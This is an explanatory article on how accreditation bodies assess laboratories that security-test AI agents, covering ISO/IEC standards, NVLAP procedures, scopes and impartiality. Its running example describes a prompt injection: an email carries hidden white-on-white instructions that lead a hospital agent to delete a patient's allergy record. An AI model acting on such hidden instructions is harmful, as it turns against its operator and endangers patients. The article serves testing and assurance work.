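# Accrediting independent laboratories that test the security of AI systems

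## What laboratories, certifiers and accreditation bodies each do

Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial for a stated list of tasks. The accreditation body that makes this finding does no testing itself. Customers and regulators rely on accreditation when they need a test result but cannot judge the tester themselves. Many buyers are in that position with security tests of AI systems.

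Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to handle its appointments mailbox by reading incoming email, finding the patient and editing the record. Before buying the agent, the hospital wants to know whether an outsider could hijack it by sending it a message, so it hires a security firm. The firm attacks the agent for two weeks and reports that few of its attacks succeeded. Nobody at the hospital can tell whether the agent is robust or the attacks were weak. If the hospital hired a second firm to check the work, it would have no way to judge that firm's work either.

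### What a security test of an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as browsers, files and code. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Software around the model turns some of that output into actions. For example, when the model writes a correctly formatted request to open a record, the software opens the record and returns its contents to the model as text. This process repeats until the task ends.

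In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this loop by hiding instructions in material an AI system reads, to make the system act against its user or operator. The model receives the hospital's instructions and a stranger's email in the same stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from correspondence. An email asking to move an appointment might also contain, in white type on a white background, an instruction to delete the penicillin allergy from the patient's file. A clerk wouldn't see that line, but the model receives it like any other text and may act on it.

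To test for this, a laboratory first has to specify the target system's model version, standing instructions, filters and permissions. If the developer changes any of these, the old result may no longer hold. The laboratory also has to specify the agent's tools, which matter as much because an agent that can only read records cannot delete an allergy, even if an email tells it to. Testers will usually want to connect the agent to a copy of the hospital's systems filled with invented patients. They then define the attacker's goal as an event that either happens or does not, such as the allergy field going blank.

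The laboratory then tries each email many times. A single try shows little because agents "behave differently on every run", according to Sensiba, an audit firm that sells AI assurance. Finally, the laboratory scores the attempts. A strict scorer counts a success only if the field changed, while a looser one also counts runs in which the agent began the deletion and stopped at a confirmation box. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal.

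Suppose the firm writes 20 emails, runs each one 50 times, and the allergy disappears in 12 of the 1,000 runs. The attack success rate is 1.2%. But if all 12 successes came from one email, that email works 24% of the time, and a real attacker who found it would send only that one. A hospital that sees only the 1.2% figure will badly underestimate its risk. A careful laboratory also runs ordinary mail through the agent, because an agent that ignored every message would have a 0% attack success rate but be useless.

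### Testing, inspection, certification, accreditation

The vocabulary for this work comes from ISO/IEC 17000, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. The second edition (ISO, 2020) defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. It defines inspection as examining an object to determine whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, "on the basis of professional judgement", to general ones.

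For AI agents, the line between testing and inspection can be hard to draw. Sending an agent a fixed set of 1,000 emails and counting the altered records is clearly testing. If an expert instead spends a week probing the agent, following hunches, and then gives an opinion on whether it is adequately protected, that work is closer to inspection, even if everyone involved calls it a test.

Issuing a verdict is a separate step from both activities. ISO calls this step attestation, which means issuing a statement, after a review and a decision, that the object meets the specified requirements. The hospital's 1.2% can be judged a pass or a fail only against a stated requirement. A test report may include the laboratory's opinion on whether the product meets such a requirement, but the report is not a certificate. ISO notes that even a formal statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by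 itself.

A developer that vouches for its own product makes a declaration. Certification means that a third party vouches for a product, process, management system or person. Accreditation means that a third party vouches for an organisation that itself tests, inspects or certifies. Under ISO's definition, accreditation covers an organisation's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific activities, and the list of those activities is called the scope of accreditation. A laboratory accredited to test encryption hardware may also test AI agents by attacking them, but its accreditation does not cover that work.

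"Third party" has a narrower meaning in ISO's terms than in ordinary speech. The tester must be independent of the system's provider and have no interest in the system as a user. ISO still classes a test as first-party if an outside firm does it on behalf of the developer and under the developer's control. If the firm instead acts for a hospital that uses the system, and under the hospital's control, the test is second-party.

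Designation is a government's authorisation of a conformity assessment body to perform specified assessment activities, according to the 2004 edition of ISO/IEC 17000, as reproduced by PTB, Germany's national metrology institute. It differs from accreditation, which records a finding about the body's competence. A government can require accreditation before it designates a body, and the two often occur together. BSI (2025), the British standards and certification company, reported that it was undergoing evaluation for both "accreditation and designation" as a notified body under the EU AI Act. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess products under EU law.

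Professional certification assesses an individual's knowledge and skill. PECB, a company that trains and certifies professionals, offers "Lead Implementer" and "Lead Auditor" certificates for AI management systems. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, extended PECB's accreditation to cover these certificates on 18 August 2026 (PECB, 2026). A firm whose staff are all certified may still use a poor test method or depend on one developer for its income, so staff certificates are not equivalent to accreditation of the firm.

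### From the product up to the accreditation body

Each kind of organisation works to its own standard. Cofrac, the French accreditation body, lists the standards it uses to accredit laboratories, inspection bodies and certifiers. Accreditation bodies themselves work to ISO/IEC 17011. The last column of the table below shows how each standard applies to the hospital's agent.

| Organisation | Standard it must meet | What it could do in the hospital's case |
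|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Attack the agent by a set method and report the results |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examine the installed agent and judge whether it meets the hospital's security requirements |
| Certifier of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Audit how the developer governs its AI work |
| Certifier of products, processes and services | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certify the agent against a published security standard |
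| Certifier of persons | ISO/IEC 17024 | Certify the skills of an individual auditor or tester |
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Accredit any of the organisations above |

Now follow the hospital's figure upwards. The claim is about a product: hidden instructions in email altered a patient's record in 12 of 1,000 attempts. The test report records the claim, and the laboratory answers for it. If the laboratory is accredited and this kind of test is within its scope, an accreditation body has assessed the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 and found it fit to do such work. The standard applies to organisations of any size, as ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17025* explains, so a security firm with six employees can apply. (ANAB, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, is a large American accreditation body.)

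The accreditation body has found that the people, methods and safeguards behind the figure of 12 meet the standard. It has not attacked the agent itself, and it does not vouch for the figure. The hospital and its regulators still have to decide whether the agent is safe enough to use on patients. UKAS is not a regulator. According to PECB, the British government appoints it through a memorandum of understanding, but it operates independently of government and does not write the standards it assesses against.

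Accreditation bodies check one another through what ISO calls peer assessment, in which representatives of other bodies in an agreement group assess a member, or a candidate for membership, against specified requirements. According to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, the organisation of that name took over the worldwide arrangement from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation and the International Accreditation Forum on 1 January 2026. Members recognise one another's accreditations, a principle that UKAS sums up as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". A British hospital could therefore rely on a laboratory that ANAB had accredited, provided the test was within the laboratory's scope.

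ISO published new editions of two standards in the table, ISO/IEC 17020 and 17024, in the spring of 2026. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* describes the main changes. Inspection bodies now fall into two categories of independence instead of three, and certifiers of persons must meet new requirements on the use of AI in the certification process. Inspection bodies have three years to move to the new edition, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. Anyone reading an accreditation certificate should therefore check which edition of the standard it names. PECB's accreditation of August 2026, for example, was still to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024.

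### A certificate about the company

The most common confusion in AI assurance is about ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run part of its affairs. ISO says the standard sets requirements for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving such a system in any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. A certifier audits the organisation against those requirements and issues a certificate if the organisation meets them.

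Accreditation bodies assess certifiers, as they do laboratories, but against different standards. For certifiers, these are ISO/IEC 17021-1 and, since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, a supplement for AI management systems. ISO (2025) explains that the supplement exists because auditors of these systems need specialised knowledge. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists both the supplement and ANAB's own Rule 59 among its requirements. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened its programme on 17 February 2025, before the supplement was published, and at first assessed certifiers against the final draft, according to its *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*.

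A developer can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certifier accredited by a respected national body even if no one has tested the developer's agent with malicious emails. The auditor examines how the company manages its AI work. That work may include attack tests, but the certificate does not report their results, and the certifier's accreditation does not involve ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. Sensiba, which certifies companies to 42001, writes that the standard "does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards actually work". Sensiba has a commercial interest in this claim, which it made when announcing a new service that audits companies against a separate standard meant to fill that gap. But the claim is consistent with ISO's own description of 42001 as a set of requirements for a management system.

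Loose wording in announcements makes this mistake easy. When UKAS announced that it had accredited BSI, its chief executive called the event "accreditation to ISO/IEC 42001". UKAS explains in the same announcement that the accreditation is to ISO/IEC 17021-1, and that BSI may now certify others against 42001. A-LIGN (2024), an American compliance firm, likewise announced "ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation". A buyer who skims either announcement could conclude that "accredited to 42001" describes an AI product or its maker. An individual also cannot hold a 42001 certificate as proof of expertise, because certification applies to the management system, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

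The announcements also conflict over who was first. ANAB launched its programme for 42001 certifiers in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. On 24 September 2024, the audit firm Schellman (2024) announced that it was the first certifier ANAB had accredited for the standard. The Dutch accreditation body, Raad voor Accreditatie, had accredited BSI by 9 December 2024, as BSI (2024) reported. According to UKAS, seven certifiers in its pilot, including Schellman and BSI, were near completion around September 2025, and twelve more were applying. BSI announced its UKAS accreditation on 17 November 2025. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), published on 27 January 2026, states that UKAS granted "the world's first accreditation" for certifying AI management systems.

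Schellman and BSI can both be right, since each claims only to have been first with a particular accreditation body. The unqualified "world's first" claim of January 2026 conflicts with accreditations that American and Dutch bodies had granted in 2024. Companies that certify individuals are now making similar claims. PECB says it is first under UKAS, while its rival TRECCERT claims a world first under ANAB.

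A certifier can issue certificates without being accredited. A-LIGN issued its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, to the AI video company Synthesia, in September 2024, and announced its accreditation by ANAB on 23 October. Nothing suggests that the audit was poor, but a customer reading the certificate in September had only A-LIGN's word that it was competent to do the audit.

### "Accreditation" outside the ISO/IEC 17011 system

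Some organisations also use "accreditation" for approvals that no ISO/IEC 17011 accreditation body has granted. Sensiba announced that ANAB had accredited the firm to certify AI management systems, which is accreditation in ISO's sense. In the same announcement, Sensiba said it had earned "provisional accreditation" to audit against AIUC-1, a private standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, with full accreditation to follow after a witnessed audit. It named no accreditation body for the AIUC-1 approval.

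The usage has some basis in ISO's vocabulary, under which an accreditation body can draw its authority from government, market acceptance or a scheme owner, the organisation that writes and maintains the rules of a certification programme. But a buyer cannot assume from the word alone that the body granting the approval works to ISO/IEC 17011, has passed peer assessment, or is independent of the business of selling certificates. The hospital would have to ask who granted the approval and against which standard.

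The hospital would have reason to ask, because AIUC-1 comes closer to its question than ISO 42001 does. Sensiba says that before a certificate is issued, an auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. On this evidence, the hospital's choice is between an ISO 42001 certificate, which has an established accreditation chain but doesn't require an attack on the agent, and an AIUC-1 certificate, which requires one but rests on an approval from a body that Sensiba doesn't name.

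## How an accreditation body assesses a security test laboratory

The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) is an accreditation body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It publishes its rules for accrediting security test laboratories, so outsiders can follow the process from application to renewal. *NVLAP Common Criteria Testing* (Leaman, 2014) describes the programme for laboratories that test products against the Common Criteria, a set of requirements.

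Common Criteria is a catalogue of security requirements for IT products. A companion document, the Common Evaluation Methodology, explains how to check whether a product meets them. Six governments, including those of the United States, France and Germany, developed both. A protection profile lists which of these requirements buyers need for a category of product, such as firewalls. A security target describes one product, the threats it should resist and the mechanisms it uses to do so. The laboratory checks the product against these documents and gives a verdict on each point.

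The scheme owner in the United States is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a partnership between NIST and the National Security Agency. NIAP reviews each laboratory's work and issues the product's certificate. NVLAP accredits the laboratories through a programme it set up at NIAP's request.

Leaman's text is formally NIST Handbook 150-20. NIST's *NVLAP Handbooks and Lab Bulletins*, a web page last updated on 9 March 2026, still lists the 2014 edition, together with four bulletins that amend or clarify it. Some of the handbook's rules are therefore out of date. For example, a 2018 bulletin doubled how often a laboratory has to demonstrate its competence on a real product.

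### The application and the first visit

A laboratory starts by writing to NIAP to declare its intent. It then records where its own procedures meet each of NVLAP's requirements. It sends NVLAP its application, fees and management system documents, and the system must already be in operation. The current form, NIST's *NVLAP General Application* (2026), lists existing programmes for the applicant to choose from. A laboratory with a new kind of security test would probably need NVLAP to create a programme first, as it did for NIAP.

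One or more assessors read the laboratory's documents before anyone visits, to check whether the laboratory would meet the requirements if its staff followed the documents exactly. If the assessors find many gaps, they can recommend a delay.

The first visit typically takes two days. The assessors look at the equipment, premises and staff, test how well the staff know the Common Criteria, and judge whether the laboratory is ready for its first evaluation. They work from two checklists, one for every NVLAP laboratory and one for this programme. NIST (2005) is an example of the second, from an earlier edition of the handbook. The assessor marks each item "X" for a nonconformity, "C" for a comment, or "OK" for something they "observed or verified at the laboratory". One item bars staff from evaluating a product they helped to develop. Another requires records detailed enough for an outsider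 to work out what the evaluators did at each step and agree with their verdict.

Leaman gives a fuller agenda for the later visits, when the laboratory has a track record to examine. After an opening meeting, the assessors interview people from every part of the laboratory, though not every employee. Staff should decline questions they don't feel qualified to answer, and the assessors are usually satisfied if the person knows whom to ask. They also read training records, internal audits and past evaluation reports, and discuss with the evaluators how they did the work.

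At the closing meeting, the assessors sort the problems they found into nonconformities, which the laboratory must correct, and comments, which it only has to consider seriously. For example, if the records show that an employee advised a firewall's maker and then evaluated the same firewall, that is a nonconformity because it breaks one of the programme's rules. The laboratory has to answer the report in writing, and NVLAP may ask for more information or charge for another visit. The laboratory must correct any nonconformity that could affect its first evaluation before that evaluation begins, and the rest before it can receive accreditation.

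### A real product as the entrance exam

After passing the visit, a laboratory must still complete a trial evaluation under NIAP's supervision before it can be accredited. It must first find a company willing to submit a product for the trial. NIAP checks that the product is suitable, since a very simple one would reveal little about the laboratory's skill. To keep the trial independent, neither the laboratory nor any other division of its parent company may provide consulting for the product.

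The company takes a risk by agreeing to this, because it may have to move the evaluation to another laboratory if the first one fails. NIAP therefore advises the company to make sure in advance that it can get the results. NIAP assigns two validators, who follow the work and check whether the laboratory uses the management system it described to NVLAP. NVLAP reviews the problems the validators report and may sit in on their meetings with the laboratory.

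At the end, NIAP sends NVLAP its assessment. NVLAP can grant accreditation, ask for more work or refuse. It can grant accreditation only if the laboratory has reached accurate verdicts, its staff have shown they understand the required checks, and its records are in order. NIAP issues the product's certificate only after NVLAP has accredited the laboratory.

NVLAP counts this evaluation as proficiency testing. In most fields that term means giving several laboratories the same item and comparing their answers, but here only one laboratory examines the product, and nobody knows the right answer beforehand. This tests the laboratory on real work, but it probably catches some errors better than others. A validator who reads the records can spot a verdict that the evidence doesn't support, but may find no sign of a flaw the laboratory never looked for.

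### Renewal, penalty points and suspension

NVLAP renews accreditation every year. Assessors return in the first renewal year and every two years after that. Typically, two assessors visit for two days. Between visits, the laboratory must report any change in key staff within 30 days. Losing key staff can lead to immediate suspension, because a laboratory's procedures are of little use without anyone competent to carry them out.

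The laboratory also has to keep completing real evaluations under NIAP's supervision. The 2014 handbook required one every two years. NIST (2018) changed this to one a year and added penalty points, modelled on those for driving offences. NIAP gives one point for a project management failure, such as an out-of-date schedule; three for a technicality, such as an incomplete report; and five for a security-related fault or an inaccurate description of a product. If a laboratory reaches 12 points within two years, NVLAP suspends its accreditation for Common Criteria testing.

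Oddly, under these weights a laboratory that files four incomplete reports reaches 12 points and loses its accreditation, at least temporarily, while one that makes two security-related errors has only 10 points and keeps it. The rules also allow NVLAP to suspend a laboratory for other reasons, including serious concerns from NIAP, so a laboratory can be suspended with fewer than 12 points. NIST's programme page, *Common Criteria Testing LAP* (2013, updated April 2025), lists the same 12-point limit.

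### Turning a general standard into a security programme

ISO/IEC 17025 applies equally to a laboratory that measures lead in paint and one that attacks software, but some of its terms need interpretation to make sense for security testing. For example, a chemist can calibrate a balance with a reference weight, but a security tester has no equivalent for a program that sends malformed data to a firewall. Much of NVLAP's handbook consists of such interpretations, and the table gives the main ones.

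| Subject in ISO/IEC 17025 | What it means for a Common Criteria laboratory |
|---|---|
| Test methods | The Common Evaluation Methodology, the checks in the protection profile, and any methods the laboratory adds |
| Calibration | Studying each test tool in isolation, to show that it checks what it claims to check and doesn't alter the product |
| Traceability | Linking each test to a specific Common Criteria requirement |
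| Premises | Isolating test networks from outside influence and keeping different customers' products apart |
| Competence | Hiring evaluators with a relevant degree or equivalent experience, and observing their work every year |
| Reports | Giving enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the evaluation and get comparable results |

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2021) also supplements ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories that work with ISO/IEC 15408 and 18045, the ISO versions of the Common Criteria and its methodology. It is the first part of a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 23532. The second part covers laboratories that test cryptographic modules against ISO/IEC 19790. A security laboratory may therefore have to follow the general standard, the specification for security testing, a national handbook and the scheme owner's instructions.

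The layers of requirements are not always updated at the same time. ISO/IEC 17025 received a new edition in 2017, and accreditations to the old one lost their recognition on 30 November 2020, according to NIST's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP)*. The Common Criteria handbook still has its 2014 structure, which follows the older clause numbers, so assessors have to match its requirements to the newer standard themselves.

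NVLAP's handbook for cryptographic testing, Handbook 150-17 (NIST, 2022), is more recent and covers laboratories that test encryption algorithms and the hardware or software modules that run them. Its assessment relies much more on examinations. Depending on the tests it wants to be accredited for, a laboratory may have to pass a proficiency exam before the assessors will schedule a visit. During the visit, the assessors can quiz the staff, and they watch how the team interacts, partly to see whether its knowledge is spread among several people.

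For some types of test, the laboratory also receives a "proficiency artifact", a test item used to check whether it can apply the method. Such an item can contain faults that the examiners already know about, which is hard to arrange with a commercial product. After the first year, the laboratory must submit at least two test reports annually and stay below 12 points over two years (NIST, 2024). For algorithm testing, NVLAP accepts a company's own laboratory if the laboratory is organisationally independent (NIST, *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-162-2025*, 2025).

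Handbook 150-17 adds nothing to ISO/IEC 17025 on how to validate a test method or estimate measurement uncertainty. Laboratories have less need for such guidance because the government's validation programmes give them detailed test requirements and, for algorithms, the test software. The security firm that wrote its own 20 emails to attack the hospital's agent had no such help. An assessor would have to examine how the firm chose those emails, and neither NVLAP handbook has guidance on judging that choice.

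### Reading a scope of accreditation

An accreditation certificate provides little information on its own. In NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), NVLAP states that the laboratory has shown "technical competence for a defined scope", so the reader also has to find the scope to learn what the accreditation covers.

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG has a security test laboratory in Britain, and UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) sets out its scope in two pages. The first page gives the laboratory's number (9849), the standard (ISO/IEC 17025:2017) and the date of issue (26 September 2025). It also lists "Information Technology Testing" as the activity at two kinds of location, KPMG's office at 15 Canada Square in London and customers' premises, provided these meet the conditions of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's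 cyber security authority.

The second page defines the work, listing "Security of IT Products and Systems" under the heading for materials and products. An AI agent is an IT system, so a reader could conclude from this entry alone that KPMG held accreditation to test one.

The column for standards and techniques narrows this considerably, because it lists only three documents, all tied to NCSC schemes. The first is version 2.7 of the NCSC's general operational requirements for test laboratories, which, from its title, seems to cover how a laboratory runs rather than how it tests. The second is a process for Foundation Grade evaluations under Commercial Product Assurance, an NCSC scheme for commercial security products. The third is version 1.2 of the principles and methodology for a scheme listed in the schedule only as CTAS.

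The schedule doesn't mention AI systems, prompt injection or attack success rates. If KPMG used its own method to test the hospital's agent, the accreditation would not cover the work, however skilled the team. If it used one of the listed NCSC methods, the accreditation might cover the work, but the hospital would still have to read the method to learn whether it covered malicious instructions hidden in email. The schedule also doesn't show how much of KPMG's security work is done under accreditation.

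### Fixed and flexible scopes

KPMG's schedule appears to be a fixed scope, which lists particular methods and often particular versions. The laboratory normally has to ask the accreditation body before using a different method under accreditation. The Common Criteria programme goes further and offers every laboratory the same scope.

A fixed scope makes clear what a laboratory may do and lets a buyer compare laboratories that use the same method, but it has to change whenever the method does. The Common Criteria options on NIST's *Information Technology Security Testing Test Method Selection List* (2008) went up to Evaluation Assurance Level 4. Each level is a package of checks, and higher levels are more demanding. NIAP later changed its scheme, and NIST's *Revision of the NVLAP Common Criteria Testing Laboratory Accreditation Program* (August 2013) announced that NVLAP would revise both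 its accreditation process and the methods on laboratories' scopes. The new handbook followed in June 2014 and covers only the first level and the checks in NIAP's protection profiles.

The cryptographic programme offers more choice, but some options depend on others. A laboratory that wants to test government identity cards must also hold accreditation for cryptographic modules and algorithms. If NVLAP suspends its accreditation for algorithms, the laboratory loses the other two as well. NVLAP can also withdraw an option altogether. On 2 September 2025, it ended accreditation for testing the Security Content Automation Protocol, a set of formats for automated security checks, according to NIST's *Termination of Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP) Testing accreditation* (2025). That option had existed since 2007.

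ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, also allows a flexible scope, in which the accreditation body approves a field of work and the laboratory's ability to develop and validate methods within it. The laboratory can modify a method or add a new one without asking first, but it has to validate the change, keep a current list of the methods it uses, and show the records to the assessors at their next visit.

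The difference would matter a great deal for the hospital. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed scope that covers "email attack set, version 1", with its 20 messages, and researchers then publish a way to hide instructions in calendar invitations. The laboratory can test for the new attack straight away, but not under its accreditation until an assessor approves version 2. By then, attackers may be using newer methods. With a flexible scope for "instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads", the laboratory could validate the new attack and use it under accreditation within days.

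A buyer learns less from the schedule when a laboratory's scope is flexible. Two laboratories with the same flexible scope might run very different attacks and report attack success rates that nobody can compare. The accreditation body's job is also harder, because it must judge whether the laboratory's staff will make good decisions about methods that don't exist yet. A flexible scope still has limits. Permission to test for hidden instructions, for example, would not cover testing whether someone could steal the model.

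Some flexibility seems unavoidable in security tests of AI agents. NVLAP's Common Criteria handbook was almost 12 years old when NIST last updated its list, and a laboratory whose scope was updated that slowly would soon be accredited for attacks that no longer worked. A sensible compromise would be to fix the parts of the test that make results comparable, such as how to define success and count attempts, and leave the choice of attacks flexible.

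### Who checks the accreditation body

NVLAP operates under American federal regulations, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) describes it as "an unbiased third party". NIST later amended those regulations so that NVLAP could follow the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17011. That standard bars an accreditation body from offering the testing or certification services it accredits, and from selling consultancy to applicants. It also bars the people who carried out an assessment from deciding on the accreditation.

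In a peer evaluation, a team from other accreditation bodies visits a body's offices, reads its files and watches its assessors carry out some assessments. Members of the agreement group then decide whether the body can join or stay. Under the rules of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, a predecessor of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, full evaluations could be up to four years apart.

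This system gives reasonable assurance that an accreditation body is run properly, but less assurance about its work in any particular field. The evaluators can watch only a sample of assessments, and an accreditation body may cover fields as different as asbestos and voting machines. The evaluators could approve the body's work on testing laboratories without ever watching it assess a security laboratory.

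Mutual recognition has limits too, because it binds only the accreditation bodies, and a scheme owner can set its own conditions. NIAP's approved laboratories must have NVLAP accreditation and meet further NIAP requirements, so KPMG's UKAS accreditation would not be enough. Governments have a separate agreement to recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, and by 2013 its members were the United States and 25 other economies. That agreement covers certified products, so it helps a firewall's maker sell abroad but does not entitle the laboratory that tested the firewall to work for NIAP.

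### Competition between accreditation bodies

Under Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, each EU member state may have only one national accreditation body. It must work on a non-profit basis and may not compete with other national bodies, and laboratories normally have to apply in their own country. The United States has no such rule, and both the government's NVLAP and private bodies such as ANAB, A2LA and Perry Johnson Laboratory Accreditation (PJLA) accredit laboratories.

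The argument against competition is that the laboratory pays for its own assessment, so if it can choose between accreditation bodies, it may prefer the one that finds fewer faults. The hospital would want the strictest assessor, but it isn't the customer. The preamble to the EU regulation makes a similar argument, that competition could turn accreditation into a commercial activity, which would not suit its role as the last check in the chain. In a newsletter for its clients, PJLA (2025) invited assessors to help it "provide the best accreditation experience possible". The invitation shows that at least one accreditation body thinks about keeping laboratories happy, though it is ordinary marketing and not evidence of lax assessment.

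Supporters of competition between accreditation bodies usually argue that bodies can compete on price, speed and service without lowering the standard, because every recognised body has to meet ISO/IEC 17011 and pass peer evaluation. A body that sold easy accreditations could lose its place in the worldwide arrangement, and its clients would then lose much of what they had paid for. Regulators can add their own conditions. A2LA reported that the US Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule to refuse recognition to any accreditation body that does not disclose who holds 5% or more of its equity or votes. Some parts of that rule took effect in September 2025, while the commission delayed others indefinitely.

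If there is only one accreditation body, laboratories have nowhere else to go when it runs short of staff or charges too much. But a second body would not have solved the staff shortage that affected NVLAP's cryptographic programme, because it would have needed the same experts. In March 2026, NVLAP's programme stopped accepting new applications, including any it had received since 1 January 2025, and gave no date for reopening, according to NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026). The shortage was in the government programme that validates cryptographic modules and helps to assess new laboratories. A NIST official told CyberScoop that staff losses had also held back that programme's work on its queue of products.

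The reply to the worry about competition is persuasive only if someone regularly looks at the laboratories' work. Peer evaluation alone is too infrequent, and too far removed from individual test reports, to catch an accreditation body that is slightly too lenient with security laboratories. NIAP, by contrast, reviews evaluations as they happen and reports penalty points to NVLAP every month. If several bodies accredited Common Criteria laboratories, NIAP could compare their laboratories' records and stop accepting accreditations from a weaker body. Competition is riskier in a new field where no scheme owner reads the reports, because a laboratory could choose a lenient accreditation body and nobody would have the results to show that the body was lenient.

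## Impartiality and how it is checked

A skilled laboratory can still issue a misleading report if the people who own it, pay it or edit its findings have a stake in the result. ISO/IEC 17025 addresses this risk in clause 4.1, which every accredited laboratory has to meet. ISO counts a laboratory with conflicts of interest as impartial if it has resolved them so that they don't affect its results.

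### What clause 4.1 requires

A laboratory must organise and manage its work to protect its impartiality, and its managers must commit to this. They may not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise the results. The laboratory must also keep looking for risks to its impartiality in its activities and in its own and its staff's relationships, and be able to show how it removes or minimises any it finds. A relationship is not automatically a risk, so a laboratory could test products for a company that owns some of its shares, provided it can show why the shareholder has no influence over the result.

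CASCO, ISO's committee for conformity assessment, sets common impartiality requirements for the standards it maintains, according to the *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, the Australian accreditation body. The rules for inspection bodies are therefore very similar to those for laboratories, but are more explicit about pay. An inspection body may not pay its inspectors in a way that influences the results.

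Clause 4.1 leaves assessors to decide what evidence they need. Suppose the security firm from the hospital example also sells tests to AI developers and applies for accreditation. The assessor would check whether any of the firm's shareholders or directors have money in the companies whose agents it tests. The firm's accounts would show whether it could afford to lose its largest customer.

Fee terms also affect impartiality. If a developer pays a fixed fee on delivery, the firm has little to gain from softening the report, though it may still want the next contract. If the developer can withhold the last third of the fee until it "accepts" the report, the firm is under much more direct pressure. Inside the firm, the assessor would check whether testers earn bonuses that depend on keeping customers, and whether the manager who approves reports is also responsible for sales.

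The complaints file may show how the firm behaves under pressure. If the firm withdrew a finding after a developer complained that it was unfair, the assessor would want to know who decided to withdraw it. ISO/IEC 17025 requires someone who took no part in the original work to decide the outcome of a complaint, or at least to review and approve it.

Earlier drafts of reports are probably the most revealing evidence. In the hospital example, a single email caused all 12 successful attacks and worked 24% of the time. Suppose the agent's developer had ordered the test, and the first draft included the 24% figure but the final report gave only the overall rate of 1.2%. The assessor could check the document's history to see who deleted the figure, then ask why. There might be a good reason, such as a counting error. But if the developer had asked for the change and nobody had recorded a technical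 reason, the testing firm would struggle to show that it had resisted commercial pressure.

### Impartiality and independence

Independence concerns the ties between two organisations, such as common owners or managers, while impartiality concerns whether the laboratory's judgement is objective. A laboratory can have one without the other. For example, an in-house laboratory may report its employer's failures honestly, while a laboratory with no ties to any developer may exaggerate what it finds because alarming results bring publicity and new customers. Clause 4.1 covers that bias too.

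ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to be impartial but does not classify them by independence. ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, requires all of them to be impartial and also classifies them by independence (CITA, *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced*, 2026).

The 2012 edition had three categories of inspection body. A Type A body was independent of everyone involved. A Type B body belonged to a larger organisation and inspected only for that organisation, while a Type C body could also inspect for outsiders. The 2026 edition keeps Type A and merges the other two into Type non-A.

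A Type A body and its staff may not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the item they inspect, or similar competing items. The body may share owners, board members or senior managers with a company that does these things, but only if these links cannot influence the inspection. A non-A body must separate its inspection work from its other activities. The same person may not build and inspect the same item unless the inspection scheme's rules explicitly allow it and the exception doesn't compromise the results.

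Accreditation bodies differ on how much the new edition changed the requirements on impartiality. UKAS reports stronger requirements on both impartiality and independence. A2LA also sees stronger rules on impartiality, and mentions threats from organisational relationships, outsourcing and financial pressure. But NATA compared the two editions clause by clause and labelled all the changes it listed in the impartiality clause "editorial" and the changes to the rules on independence "major". Judging by NATA's comparison, the duty to be impartial is much the same as before, although managers must now consider threats to impartiality in their regular reviews.

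The new categories may be looser for in-house inspectors. The 2012 edition barred a Type B body as a whole from designing or making the items it inspected. NATA traces the non-A rules to the old Type C, which relied mainly on having different people inspect the items than designed or made them. Both sets of categories will stay in use until the changeover ends in March 2029, according to INAB, the Irish accreditation body.

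The ISO/IEC 17020 categories would be useful for AI security tests. For example, a company that tests agents for prompt injection might also sell a filter against it, so every weakness it finds helps to sell the filter. The company would have trouble qualifying as Type A, particularly if the agent's developer offered a competing filter. Some details would need adapting. Read literally, the ban on "use" would disqualify an evaluator whose staff write their reports with the developer's model.

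A buyer can normally find an inspection body's type on its accreditation schedule. Laboratory schedules have no such entry, so a buyer has to ask whether a laboratory has ties to a developer.

### Could a developer's own red team be accredited?

AI developers often have an in-house red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Such a team could apply for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, because a laboratory can be part of a larger company as long as the company defines which part it is.

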